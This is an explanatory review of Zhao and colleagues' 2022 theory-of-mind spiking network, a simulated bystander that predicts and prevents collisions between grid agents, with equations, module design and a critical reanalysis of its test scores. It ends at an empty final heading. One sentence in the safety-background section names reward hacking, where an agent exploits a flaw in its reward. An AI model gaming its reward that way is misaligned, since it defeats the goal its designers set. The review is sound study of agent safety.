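# The 2022 theory-of-mind spiking network by Zhuoya Zhao and colleagues for reducing safety risks to other agents

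## The aim of the paper and the ideas it builds on

In April 2022, five researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a neural network that predicts when another agent is about to collide. They placed it inside one of three simulated agents that move on a grid. When the network predicts a collision, that agent stops the one in danger. The prediction relies on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, aims and other mental states to others and use these to predict their behaviour. The network is called ToM-SNN, short for "theory of mind spiking neural network", and consists of spiking neurons, units that communicate by brief pulses as nerve cells do.

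*A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022), published in *Frontiers in Neuroscience* on 14 April, describes the design and its tests. Zhuoya Zhao, Enmeng Lu and Feifei Zhao share first authorship, Yi Zeng is the corresponding author, and Yuxuan Zhao is the fifth author. A *Corrigendum* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022), published on 19 May, added two missing citations, one for a quoted definition of how groups of neurons encode a stimulus and one for a quoted remark about neural networks as black boxes. It did not change the experiments or conclusions.

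### Helping the agent in danger instead of retraining it

Zhao and colleagues give two reasons why an agent can walk into danger. It may hold a false belief, such as thinking a path is clear when a wall hides someone. Or it may have a bad policy, where a "policy" is an agent's fixed way of choosing actions. Such an agent may see the other walker and carry on because the rewards that trained it counted only its distance from the goal. A bystander elsewhere on the grid can often see what the endangered agent cannot. If the bystander can also work out how that agent tends to behave, it can step in before the collision. People often do this for one another, and Zhao and colleagues want self-driving cars and service robots to do the same.

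Most of the safety research that Zhao and colleagues cite focuses on the agent at risk. Amodei and colleagues in 2016 and Leike and colleagues in 2017 listed problems including harmful side effects, unsafe exploration during learning, and reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward. The remedies in the paper's survey all change the agent whose behaviour causes the problem, through better reward functions, learning from human guidance, or limits on what it may try while it learns. Zhao and colleagues leave that agent alone: "We do not attempt to optimize the agent model". A helper that works this way could protect agents that nobody can retrain, and they hope that it might one day protect humans too.

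The approach works only if a bystander is present, has a clear view and predicts correctly. It also doesn't address many of the problems on those two lists, since a bystander can foresee a collision but can't see that somebody specified a reward badly. The paper's phrase "a new perspective for solving AI safety problems" is fair for collisions but too broad for the rest. The group's announcement, *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others*, describes the contribution more accurately as helping other agents "avoid danger in an active way".

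### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The standard test of theory of mind, the Sally-Anne test, uses a short story. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks a child where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Most four-year-olds answer correctly, but most three-year-olds point to the box, where the marble really is. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) traces the test to work by Wimmer and Perner in 1983 and by Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith in 1985.

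Sally's belief has to be false for the test to show whether a child is tracking her belief or the marble's actual location. If she had watched the move, a child could answer correctly by saying where the marble is, without thinking about Sally. A collision behind a wall has the same structure. The bystander sees both walkers, but one of the walkers sees an empty path. A bystander that assumed everyone shares its view would wrongly expect that walker to stop.

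Psychologists have also designed versions without spoken questions, for children too young to answer them. Southgate and colleagues recorded where 25-month-olds looked when they anticipated an actor's reach. Senju and colleagues had 18-month-olds try on a blindfold that was opaque for some infants and secretly see-through for others. They then tested what the infants expected an adult wearing an identical-looking blindfold to do. The group modeled its first robot tests on these two experiments.

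### Brain-ToM, the model of 2020

Three of the ToM-SNN authors, Lu, Feifei Zhao and Yuxuan Zhao, had already worked with Zeng on Brain-ToM, a model that Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) installed on humanoid robots in *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind*. The robots first learned from their own experience. In 50 training trials they learned that an object still exists when a box covers it. In another 160 they learned when they could see an object and when they could not, for instance because they were blindfolded or had their heads turned. Half of the design rests on the assumption that a robot can judge what another robot sees from what it would see itself.

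In the blindfold test, a red robot watches a blue one. The experimenter hides a toy ladybird in a yellow box on the left, holds a blindfold in front of the blue robot, moves the ladybird to a green box on the right, and takes the blindfold away. The red robot must then point to where the blue robot believes the ladybird is, and afterwards to where it believes the ladybird is itself. Red robots whose own blindfold had been opaque pointed to yellow and then to green, while those whose blindfold had been transparent pointed to green both times. The two blindfolds looked identical and both groups saw the same images during the test, so the difference must have come from the robots' earlier experience.

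Zeng and colleagues also checked whether the red robot was simply reacting to the presence of a blindfold. When they laid the blindfold on the desk, or held it where it did not block the blue robot's view, the red robot correctly answered that the blue robot had seen the move. In the turn-around test, the blue robot either turns its back while the ladybird changes boxes or, in the control condition, keeps watching. The red robot passed both tests in 20 runs out of 20. This shows good reliability, but 20 repetitions of one scene with two boxes are little evidence of how the model would perform in a different scene.

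The researchers then deliberately damaged the model. With two or fewer working neurons in the hidden layer that handles visual access, the robot could still learn about its own blindfold but failed to infer what the other robot saw. It also failed when they cut the connections that suppress its own perspective in favour of the other's.

Brain-ToM's one large gap, which matters for safety, is that it can handle only agents that act as it does. It can infer what another agent believes, but it cannot represent that two agents with the same belief may act differently. Suppose a wall hides an oncoming walker from two pedestrians. A reckless pedestrian goes straight ahead, while a cautious one, trained to keep away from walls, moves to the side and needs no help. Zhao and colleagues kept Brain-ToM's way of separating the two perspectives and added a part that infers the other agent's policy, a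 part that predicts its next action, and a link to the bystander's own decisions. They also ran Brain-ToM in their gridworld, where its scores hardly changed with the type of pedestrian.

### Other models the paper compares itself with

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) treat theory of mind as Bayesian inference. Their model assumes that people act fairly efficiently on their desires and beliefs, and infers those desires and beliefs from their movements. In their example, a student walks past a Korean food truck, looks round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck there and turns back to the Korean one. Human observers infer that he was hoping for the Mexican truck, which is nowhere in the scene, and so does the model. Zhao and colleagues credit this line of work with making terms such as "belief"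 and "desire" explicit and so easier to interpret.

ToMnet, the network of Rabinowitz and colleagues, has no such theory built in and learns to predict agents by observing many of them. In a gridworld version of the Sally-Anne test, objects sometimes swapped places out of an agent's sight, and ToMnet correctly predicted that the agent would head for the old location. How much understanding this shows is in dispute. A later test of a variant called ToMnet-N, published in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), attributed its success mostly to patterns in the training data, about a tenth of which consisted of false-belief scenarios. However, Rabinowitz and colleagues had found that a ToMnet trained without any swaps made much the same predictions, which simple memorisation of such scenes does not easily explain. ToMnet only observes,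 and its creators listed building it into an acting agent as future work.

The closest forerunner of ToM-SNN is the "ethical robot" in Winfield's *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018), which already predicted harm to another agent and stepped in to prevent it. The robot carries a simulator of itself and its surroundings and tries out each possible move in it before making one. When it predicts that another robot, standing in for a human, is heading for danger, it leaves its own path and crosses the other's. The other robot halts, and the ethical robot returns to its errand. Zhao and colleagues object that Winfield's experiments do not bring out a conflict between two perspectives. This is true of the rescue experiments, where the ethical robot assumes that the other will keep moving in a straight line unless it meets an obstacle, regardless of what it can see. ToM-SNN adds a prediction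 that depends on the other agent's view and policy.

### Spiking neurons and how they learn

Zhao and colleagues use spiking neurons because they want a model that resembles the brain, not because preventing collisions requires them. They regard the model's learning rules as more biologically plausible than backpropagation, the usual method, which passes errors backwards through a network's layers.

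Each unit is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has a voltage V that rises with input and leaks back towards a resting value:

τₘ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I  (1)

Here I is the input current, R the resistance of the cell membrane, and τₘ a time constant that sets how fast the voltage responds. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and returns to its resting voltage. Zhao and colleagues set the resting voltage at −75 mV, the threshold at −55 mV and τₘ at 20 ms. If a neuron at rest receives a constant drive R I of 40 mV, its voltage after t milliseconds is −75 + 40(1 − e^(−t/20)) mV. To fire, it must rise by 20 mV, half of the drive, which takes 20 × ln 2, or about 14 ms. If the drive continues, the neuron fires again about every 14 ms. With a drive of 25 mV, each spike takes about 32 ms, and a drive below 20 mV never produces one. Stronger input therefore produces more spikes,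 and the network's outputs are based on spike counts.

Learning changes the weight w of a connection, the strength with which one neuron drives the next. The basic rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP, in which the change depends on which of the two neurons fired first. With Δt as the time of the input spike minus the time of the output spike:

STDP(Δt) = A₊ e^(Δt/τ₊) if Δt < 0  
STDP(Δt) = −A₋ e^(−Δt/τ₋) if Δt > 0  (2)

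The paper's constants are A₊ = 0.925, A₋ = 0.1 and 20 ms for both τ₊ and τ₋. An input spike 10 ms before the output spike may have helped to cause it, so the rule strengthens the connection by 0.925 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.56. An input spike 10 ms after the output spike came too late to contribute, so the rule weakens the connection by 0.1 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.06. For the same interval between spikes, strengthening is therefore more than nine times as large as weakening.

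STDP on its own responds to which neurons tend to fire together, regardless of whether the result was good. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, illustrate this with an animal in a T-shaped maze. When the animal turns left at the junction, the cells that represent the junction and the cells that represent "turn left" are active together whether or not there is food at the end, so timing alone would strengthen their connection in both cases. The brain seems to need a further signal for success, and the chemical messenger dopamine is the best-known candidate.

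Reward-modulated STDP, or R-STDP, adds that signal. The timing rule no longer alters the weight directly. It feeds an eligibility trace e, which Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, describe as a flag at the connection that leads to a change only if a further factor arrives while the flag is set:

de/dt = −e/τₑ + STDP(Δt) δ(t − t_pre/post)  (3)

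dw/dt = e r  (4)

The δ in equation 3 is an instantaneous pulse at the moment of a spike, so each pair of spikes makes the trace jump by the amount from equation 2. The trace then fades with time constant τₑ, and in equation 4 the reward r multiplies what remains. Zhao and colleagues set τₑ to 5 ms. Less than one per cent of the trace remains after 25 ms, so a reward has to follow the spikes almost at once. That is easy to arrange in a simulation, but it is much shorter than the delays of seconds that eligibility traces are meant to explain in animals.

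Because equation 4 is a product, a negative reward reverses the direction of learning. The table gives the initial rate of weight change, per millisecond, for the two spike pairs above if the reward arrives immediately.

| Order of spikes, 10 ms apart | Reward +1 | No reward | Reward −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input before output | +0.56 | 0 | −0.56 |
| Output before input | −0.06 | 0 | +0.06 |

After a wrong answer, connections weaken most if their spikes came just before the output, because they probably helped to produce it. Connections whose spikes came too late to affect the output get slightly stronger.

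## How the network gets from what it sees to a verdict of safe or unsafe

ToM-SNN passes information through four modules at every time step. Suppose pedestrian 2 is about to step past the end of a wall while pedestrian 1 approaches from the far side. The bystander can see both. Its perspective taking module supplies pedestrian 2's view, and its policy inference module labels pedestrian 2 as reckless, experienced or cautious. An experienced agent falls between the other two because it avoids the agents it can see but does not keep away from walls. The action prediction module uses the view and the label to predict pedestrian 2's next move. The state evaluation module then classifies the resulting position as safe or unsafe.

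Zhao and colleagues modelled each module on a brain area that neuroscientists associate with theory of mind. The table lists each module's brain area, the sizes of its input and output layers, and how it learns.

| Module | Brain area | Input neurons | Output neurons | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking | Temporo-parietal junction, inferior frontal gyrus | 1,176 | 588 | None, fixed weights |
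| Policy inference | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 14 | 18 | R-STDP, reward from the true policy label |
| Action prediction | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 1,764 | 30 | R-STDP, reward from the actual move |
| State evaluation | Anterior cingulate cortex | 588 | 12 | STDP |

### Encoding the grid and counting the votes

Zhao and colleagues represent an agent's observation of the seven-by-seven grid with 12 neurons per cell, or 588 in total. Four of the 12 are for features of walls and eight are for features of other agents, though they do not list the features. They call the scheme population coding, meaning that a group of neurons represents something jointly. Each input neuron stands for one position. Six output neurons represent each possible answer, so the five moves take 30 neurons and the two verdicts take 12. Because the weights start at random values, a single output neuron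 might fire strongly by chance, and six together give a less ambiguous answer.

In the three modules that learn, every input neuron connects directly to every output neuron, with no hidden layer in between. The current into output neuron j is the sum of its weights from the input neurons that are firing:

I_j(t) = Σᵢ w_ji S_i(t)  (5)

Here S is 1 when a neuron fires and 0 when it does not. The current drives the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron of equation 1, which the simulation updates in small steps of length dt:

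V_j(t) = V_j(t−1) + (dt/τₘ) [−V_j(t−1) + V_rest + R I_j(t)]  (6)

S_j(t) = 1 if V_j(t) ≥ V_th, otherwise 0  (7)

At the end of the run, the network adds up the spikes of all the neurons in each population p and outputs the answer whose population fired most:

c_p = Σⱼ Σₜ S_j(t)  (8)

p_max = argmax_p c_p  (9)

For example, suppose a run has 50 steps of 1 ms each. The sample command for the group's public code, BrainCog's *ToM*, also uses 50 steps. If each of the six neurons for "up" receives a steady drive of 40 mV, it fires at steps 14, 28 and 42, so the population produces 18 spikes. If each of the six neurons for "left" receives 25 mV, it fires once, at step 32, so that population produces 6 spikes and "up" wins. In the action prediction module, the populations also inhibit one another, which suppresses the losers further. Only the winning answer goes on to the next stage, so the margin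 of the win has no effect there.

### What the other agent can see

The perspective taking module receives two complete descriptions of the grid, the bystander's own view and pedestrian 2's, and outputs a single description. In the account of the brain that Zhao and colleagues follow, the temporo-parietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, holds both views, and the inferior frontal gyrus suppresses one's own view when the two conflict. The circuit that imitates this process comes from Brain-ToM, and its weights are fixed.

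Zeng and colleagues built the network from several small groups of neurons, including one that holds the robot's own view and another that holds the other robot's view. A set of inhibitory neurons carries a copy of the other robot's view and cancels whatever matches it in the robot's own view. Any activity that remains indicates a conflict between the two. This activity excites the inferior frontal gyrus, which then silences it, so the other robot's view is the only output at first. Meanwhile, another group stores a copy of the robot's own view and later releases it as a second output.

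Suppose three neurons in the blindfold test stand for "ladybird on the right", "no blindfold" and "blindfold". The red robot's own view is (1, 1, 0), and its description of the blue robot is (1, 0, 1). Removing what the two share from the red robot's own view leaves (0, 1, 0). The inferior frontal gyrus silences this remainder, which gives the correct output, (1, 0, 1). If the gyrus is disconnected, the remainder mixes with the description of the blue robot and gives (1, 1, 1), which represents a robot as both wearing a blindfold and not wearing one. When Zeng and colleagues cut this connection, the output matched neither view.

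The extra stage takes time only when the two views differ. In the turn-around test, reasoning in the areas involved took 87.3 ms for a false belief and 16.1 ms for a true one. The true belief took less time because the two views were identical and the inferior frontal gyrus stayed inactive.

Brain-ToM used similar inhibition a second time, to suppress the robot's own belief when it answered. With only the perspective circuit connected, the red robot correctly inferred the blue robot's belief but still tended to point to where the red robot itself believed the ladybird was. For ToM-SNN, Zhao and colleagues describe suppressing only the bystander's view. That may be enough, because ToM-SNN has to predict one move rather than choose between two stored beliefs.

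The circuit can't compute Pedestrian 2's line of sight, only select it as the view to use, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain how the bystander obtains it. *Brain-Cog*, a 2022 paper by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues on the group's software platform, gives a method for a refined version of the model. The method assumes that the agent knows the environment and can place itself at the other's position. One matrix has a 1 for every cell visible from that position, and a second has a 1 for every cell that holds an object. The other's view has a 1 only where both matrices do. For example, if a wall hides the last two cells in a row of four, the visible cells are (1, 1, 0, 0). If objects stand in the second and fourth cells, (0, 1, 0, 1), the other's view is (0, 1, 0, 0), which leaves out the object behind the wall.

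If the 2022 experiments used this method, an ordinary geometric calculation did the difficult part of perspective taking, and the spiking circuit passed on the result. The method also could never let the bystander infer that pedestrian 2 sees something the bystander does not, because the overlap can contain only what is already on the bystander's own map.

### What kind of agent it is

The policy inference module stands for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Its reward during training depends on the gap between the label it predicts and the true one:

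e_bs = −|predicted label − true label| × γ + β  (10)

Zhao and colleagues set γ to 2 and β to 1, which they say keeps the reward between −1 and +1. A correct label gives a reward of +1, which replaces r in equation 4.

The formula subtracts one label from another, so the labels must be numbers, but the paper does not give them. If they were 0, 1 and 2, confusing the two extremes would give a reward of −3, which is outside the stated range. Rewards stay within that range only if no two labels are more than 1 apart. But then at least two of the three labels must be within 0.5 of each other, and confusing those two gives a reward of zero or more. For example, if reckless is 0, experienced 0.5 and cautious 1, labelling a reckless agent experienced gives a reward of 0, so the weights do not change and the module learns nothing from the mistake. The code may avoid this problem by counting every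 wrong label as a difference of 1.

The module's input is also unclear. In describing the architecture, Zhao and colleagues say it is the preprocessed positions of visible agents now and one step earlier. In describing the training, they instead list 14 neurons, six that carry the policy label from the previous step and eight that encode "the difference of perspective and others' safety status".

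The inputs in the second version make sense as clues to an agent's policy. An agent that walks into somebody it can see is probably reckless, while one that walks into somebody behind a wall may be experienced and merely mistaken. However, this version needs a verdict on safety as an input, and the network produces that verdict last, so earlier verdicts would have to feed back into the module. It is also unclear how six input neurons can carry a label that takes 18 neurons at the output. The two descriptions might be compatible if the preprocessing turns positions into these eight signals, but then much of the inference about policy happens in code that the paper does not describe. Zeng and colleagues name the policy inference module in *Brain-Cog* but do not explain it either.

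### What it will do next

The action prediction module stands for the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the front of the brain. It takes pedestrian 2's view and policy label and outputs one of five moves: up, down, left, right or stay. The reward compares the prediction with the move that the agent actually makes:

e_action = 1 if predicted move = actual move, otherwise −1  (11)

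This signal is easier to obtain than a policy label, since a bystander can collect it just by watching.

Zhao and colleagues write that the input joins the view to the policy label. Joining 588 neurons to 18 would make 606, but the module has 1,764 input neurons, exactly three times 588. It most likely has a separate copy of the view for each policy and activates only the copy for the inferred one. This design would make sense because it lets the module learn unrelated responses to a wall for cautious and reckless agents. A few extra neurons for the label couldn't do this, since without a hidden layer they could only favour or disfavour each move by the same amount in every situation. The module would then amount to three predictors, each with 588 × 30 = 17,640 connections.

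This account leaves out the agent's goal. A reckless agent considers only how much closer each move brings it to its goal, and the agents on the grid have different goals, so the bystander must know or infer pedestrian 2's goal. The paper does not say which. Zhao and colleagues include the goal's location in what an agent observes when making its own decisions, but they encode that observation with the same 588 neurons, which they assign entirely to walls and other agents. If they supplied the goal directly, the bystander had information that a self-driving car would often lack about a stranger crossing the road.

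### Whether to step in

The bystander applies the predicted move to its map to get pedestrian 2's next state. The state evaluation module, which represents the anterior cingulate cortex on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, then classifies this state as "safe" or "unsafe". The module learns by STDP without a reward, and Zhao and colleagues consider this simpler rule sufficient because there are only two answers. A collision serves as the training label by making the "unsafe" neurons fire. STDP strengthens the connections to them from input neurons that fired just before, so a similar state can later make them fire before a collision happens.

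The verdict covers only the next step and depends partly on where pedestrian 1 moves in that step. Zhao and colleagues do not explain whether the bystander also predicts that move. They trained the network for 300 episodes on grids that contained either two agents, or one agent and walls.

Zhao and colleagues fixed the bystander's response to each verdict in advance, instead of having the bystander learn it. If the verdict is "unsafe", the bystander stops pedestrian 2 from moving on. If it is "safe", the bystander pursues its own goal, using a separate decision module that learned by R-STDP which moves bring it closer to that goal.

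### The case for separate modules

If the layers are fully connected, as Zhao and colleagues state, policy inference has 14 × 18 = 252 connections, action prediction has 1,764 × 30 = 52,920 and state evaluation has 588 × 12 = 7,056. The total is 60,228 trainable connections, 88 per cent of them in action prediction.

Zhao and colleagues divide the work among modules instead of training one network to go straight from the grid to a verdict. The better of their two reasons is that people can read what passes between the modules. If the bystander fails to prevent a collision, a researcher can check whether the view, the label, the predicted move or the verdict was wrong. A researcher could also change the label from "reckless" to "cautious" by hand and see whether the predicted move changes. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that large language models,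 by default, have no internal belief that anyone can edit in this way. It also cites 2021 work by Oguntola and colleagues in which training on explicit beliefs and intentions improved both interpretability and accuracy.

A drawback of readable categories is that somebody must choose them beforehand and supply the correct labels. ToM-SNN has to give an agent one of its three labels even if the agent's habit fits none of them. A similar design in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) also relies on predefined intentions and true labels, such as the intention to pick up an onion in a cooking game. But it outputs a probability for each intention, which indicates how uncertain the prediction is, while ToM-SNN passes on only the winning label.

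Labels may not be necessary for learning beliefs. The model in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) learned beliefs without them. On text-based tests, it often predicted actions as well as or better than methods that had labels, though it was less consistent at predicting the beliefs themselves. Changing its inferred beliefs systematically changed its predicted actions, so researchers can test a model's beliefs by intervention even if nobody labelled them in training.

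The second reason that Zhao and colleagues give is that the network should need less training, since a new feature of the task should require retraining only the module that deals with it. This holds for some changes, such as a new kind of danger, which might affect only state evaluation. However, a fourth policy would need a new population in policy inference, and another 17,640 connections in action prediction if that module keeps one copy of the view per policy. A new type of object could change the encoding that most of the modules share. Zhao and colleagues report no experiment in which they retrained a single module, so the reduction in training is plausible but untested.

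### How closely the design follows the brain

The learning rules have the strongest claim to biological plausibility because they need only the spikes at each connection and, in two of the modules, a shared reward. But none of the learned modules has a hidden layer, which is where the need for backpropagation arises, so these experiments do not show that the rules could replace backpropagation in a deeper network. The comparison of the reward with dopamine is weaker, because dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, whereas equation 10 measures the distance from a correct label that the designers provide.

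Action prediction matches its brain area well, but the match varies between modules. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, a review by Morishita and Suzuki (2026), links the lateral prefrontal cortex to errors in predicting what another person will choose, which is close to what equation 11 measures. It links the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to errors in predicting the rewards that others receive, which is different from recognising somebody's habits. Suzuki and colleagues found much the same division in a 2012 experiment, according to *Minimalist Social-Affective Value for Use in Joint Action*. Zhao and colleagues cite that experiment in support of their design. They also cite work that connects the prefrontal cortex as a whole with representing people's traits, so placing policy inference somewhere in it is defensible.

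The evidence for the inhibition circuit is better from patients than from brain imaging. *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning* describes studies of people with brain damage that suggest a separate mechanism for setting aside one's own perspective. In the imaging study *False Belief Reasoning in Adults with and without Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus was associated with conflicting beliefs only when the researchers relaxed their statistical threshold.

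Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, concludes that neuroscience cannot yet strongly inform the design of machine theory-of-mind systems, and notes that researchers still disagree about whether the brain has specialised structures for theory of mind. Two models from Zhao's group give this view some support. The part named after the anterior cingulate cortex detects collisions in ToM-SNN, whereas in Brain-ToM it learned that hidden objects continue to exist and worked out beliefs about where they were.

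## The gridworld tests and what they show

Zhao and colleagues built the seven-by-seven grid with PyGame, a Python library for games. Agents cannot pass through walls, and they can see the whole grid except for cells hidden behind walls. The bystander, pedestrian 1 and pedestrian 2 each have their own goal.

### The rewards behind the three policies

A reckless, an experienced and a cautious agent differ only in the reward that trained them. For a reckless agent it depends on D, the straight-line distance to the goal:

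r = (D_(t−1) − D_t) / D_(t−1)  (12)

An agent earns 0.2 for a step straight towards a goal five cells away, 0.5 for one from two cells away, and 1 for the last step. It gets a negative reward for moving away from the goal. The reward formula does not include other agents.

The experienced agent has the same reward with a penalty for collisions:

r = −5 if the agent collides, otherwise as in equation 12  (13)

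The penalty is larger than the total reward, less than 3, that the agent could get by walking directly from one corner of the grid to the opposite corner.

The cautious agent's reward also uses W, the distance to the wall. On the most natural reading it has three cases:

r = −5 if the agent collides  
r = (W_t − W_(t−1)) / W_(t−1) if W_(t−1) ≤ 1  
r as in equation 12 otherwise  (14)

An agent right next to a wall gets no reward for approaching its goal, only for moving away from the wall. Stepping from one cell away to two gives a reward of 1, the same as reaching the goal. This keeps the agent clear of blind corners, but if the goal is close to a wall, the agent might get stuck repeatedly approaching it and backing off. That may be why Zhao and colleagues remark that cautious agents sometimes behave erratically.

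### Three pedestrians at a blind corner

Suppose pedestrian 2 is heading east toward a goal four cells ahead. The cell directly south of pedestrian 2 is the north end of a wall that runs north to south. Pedestrian 1 is walking north along the far side of this wall. The bystander can see both pedestrians, but pedestrian 2 can't see pedestrian 1. If both pedestrians keep going, they will enter the same cell on the next step.

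A reckless pedestrian 2 steps east because the move earns it 0.25. It would do the same without the wall, so the bystander needs to know only pedestrian 2's policy.

An experienced pedestrian 2 walks on too, because it can't see pedestrian 1 and the path looks empty. If it could see pedestrian 1, it would wait or go round to avoid the collision penalty of 5. A bystander that judged by its own view of the grid would therefore expect pedestrian 2 to stop, and would leave it alone.

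A cautious pedestrian 2 is one cell from the wall. Going east would take it to a distance of 1.41 and earn 0.41, while going north would take it to a distance of 2 and earn 1. It goes north and needs no help. (A reward that added the wall term to the goal term would lead it to the same choice.)

| Pedestrian 2 | Prediction from the bystander's view | Prediction from pedestrian 2's view | Actual move |
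|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | East, unsafe | East, unsafe | East |
| Experienced | Waits, safe | East, unsafe | East |
| Cautious | North, safe | North, safe | North |

Only the experienced pedestrian's predicted move depends on whose view the bystander uses. The reckless pedestrian has the same false belief about the path, but that belief doesn't affect its moves. So the runs with an experienced pedestrian test false-belief reasoning, while the runs with the other two types mainly test whether the bystander can recognise a policy.

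### How the tests ran

None of the 300 training episodes combined two agents with walls, so training never included a walker hidden behind a wall. The test grids had walls and three agents, so the bystander had to combine what it had learned about walls and about collisions. A success is therefore more impressive than if the test had repeated the training scenes.

Zhao and colleagues ran 100 test episodes, with random walls and starting positions, for each policy of pedestrian 2. They did not tell the bystander which policy pedestrian 2 was using. Pedestrian 1 and the bystander were always reckless. An episode ended when all three agents had reached their goals, and it contained at most one danger at a time.

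In Zhao and colleagues' illustrated examples, the bystander first watches part of pedestrian 2's walk in one grid, infers its policy, and then meets pedestrian 2 in another grid that contains a danger. They do not say whether the bystander had such a preview before every scored episode. If it didn't, it sometimes had to infer a policy from only a move or two.

Each agent received a score P at the end:

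P = max(50 − 3t − L_collision − L_help, 0)  (15)

Here t is the number of steps the agent took to reach its goal. L_collision is 40 if the agent collided and L_help is 10 if it helped somebody; otherwise they are zero. An agent that arrives in four steps scores 38, or 28 if it also helped. An agent that collides and takes at least four steps scores zero, but so does one that wanders for 17 steps without colliding, so a score of zero does not prove a collision. Zhao and colleagues plotted collisions separately.

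### What happened to pedestrian 2

Without the network, pedestrian 2's safety depended on its policy. Cautious pedestrians rarely got into danger but were less likely to score highly than experienced ones. Reckless pedestrians were the least likely of the three to score highly, though they often came to no harm because many of the random grids contained no danger.

When the bystander had the network, reckless and experienced pedestrians had clearly fewer collisions and fewer scores of zero. Reckless pedestrians also reached high scores more often. Results for cautious pedestrians hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues present these results as histograms and give no collision counts in the text, so the size of the improvement is hard to state or to compare with other methods.

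Zhao and colleagues treat the cautious pedestrian too generously. They explain the lack of change by saying that the network recognises a cautious pedestrian as safe, and add that cautious agents sometimes behave erratically and that their remaining risk "can be ignored" in judging the network. But a fair evaluation would count a cautious pedestrian's collision while the bystander looks on as a missed rescue, whatever the cause.

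### How often the bystander stepped in

Zhao and colleagues report the bystander's average score and its spread for both ToM-SNN and Brain-ToM. They do not report how often the bystander helped, but these figures are enough to estimate it.

Suppose the spread is a standard deviation and comes entirely from the 10 points that helping costs. If the bystander helps in a fraction p of episodes, the standard deviation of its score is

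s = 10 √(p(1 − p))  (16)

For a reckless pedestrian s is 3.83, so p(1 − p) is 0.147 and p is about 0.18. The other solution, 0.82, doesn't fit because helping that often would have made the average far lower than the reported one. Adding back the 10p points lost by helping gives the score of a bystander that did not help.

| Model and pedestrian 2 | Bystander's reported score | Estimated share of episodes with help | Estimated score without help |
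|---|---|---|---|
| ToM-SNN, reckless | 35.93 ± 3.83 | 18% | 37.7 |
| ToM-SNN, experienced | 37.28 ± 2.42 | 6% | 37.9 |
| ToM-SNN, cautious | 37.76 ± 0.82 | under 1% | 37.8 |
| Brain-ToM, reckless | 36.00 ± 3.74 | 17% | 37.7 |
| Brain-ToM, experienced | 36.18 ± 3.77 | 17% | 37.9 |
| Brain-ToM, cautious | 36.26 ± 3.58 | 15% | 37.8 |

The last column is a check on the assumption. The estimates of p come only from the spreads, yet when the averages are corrected using these estimates, all six are within about 0.2 points of one another and close to 38, the score for a four-step walk.

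Zhao and colleagues' label of "variance" for the spread doesn't fit the bystander's average score. A variance of 3.83 would mean that the bystander helped reckless pedestrians in about 4 per cent of episodes, which would lower its average by 0.4 points. Its average is 1.8 points lower with reckless pedestrians than with cautious ones.

The fit is even closer with whole numbers of episodes. If the bystander helped in 18 of 100 episodes and took one extra step in nine others, its average score would be 35.93 and its standard deviation 3.83, exactly as reported for the reckless pedestrian. If it never helped and took one extra step in eight episodes, the figures would be 37.76 and 0.82, exactly as reported for the cautious pedestrian. So the bystander may never have stopped a cautious pedestrian. The minimum scores would settle this, since helping even once would lower the minimum to 28 or less.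 Zhao and colleagues announce these minimums but do not print them.

By the same arithmetic, the bystander needed four steps in nearly every episode, although the walls and pedestrians may have varied widely between test grids. If its start and goal had been scattered freely over the grid, its step counts and scores would have varied much more.

### What the comparison with Brain-ToM isolates

Brain-ToM can represent other agents only as copies of itself. The bystander using it in this test was reckless, so it should have treated every pedestrian as reckless. The estimates are consistent with this, since the bystander stepped in at nearly the same rate for all three kinds of pedestrian, close to the rate with ToM-SNN for reckless ones.

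ToM-SNN's policy label seems to have removed most of the stops for experienced pedestrians and nearly all of them for cautious ones, raising the bystander's average by 1.10 and 1.50 points respectively. Zhao and colleagues report no significance tests. If the episodes were independent, the first difference is roughly 2.5 times its standard error (the amount chance alone would typically shift it) and the second roughly 4 times, so both are probably real. For reckless pedestrians, Brain-ToM scored 0.07 points higher, a difference chance could easily produce.

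However, a higher score for the bystander isn't good in itself, because a bystander that never helped would average about 38, better than either model, while preventing no collisions. Fewer stops are an improvement only if the omitted ones were unnecessary. Checking this requires knowing how often pedestrian 2 collided under Brain-ToM, which Zhao and colleagues do not report. If Brain-ToM's extra stops prevented some collisions that ToM-SNN did not, the ranking could reverse. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their model helps others "as much as possible" while keeping its own losses small, but the scores support only the claim about losses.

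The comparison also doesn't test the false-belief claim. Both models contain the circuit that suppresses the bystander's own perspective, so comparing them can't show what that circuit contributes. It is unclear how Zhao and colleagues adapted Brain-ToM, which they had built for a robot choosing between two boxes, to predict moves on a grid.

### The tests that are missing

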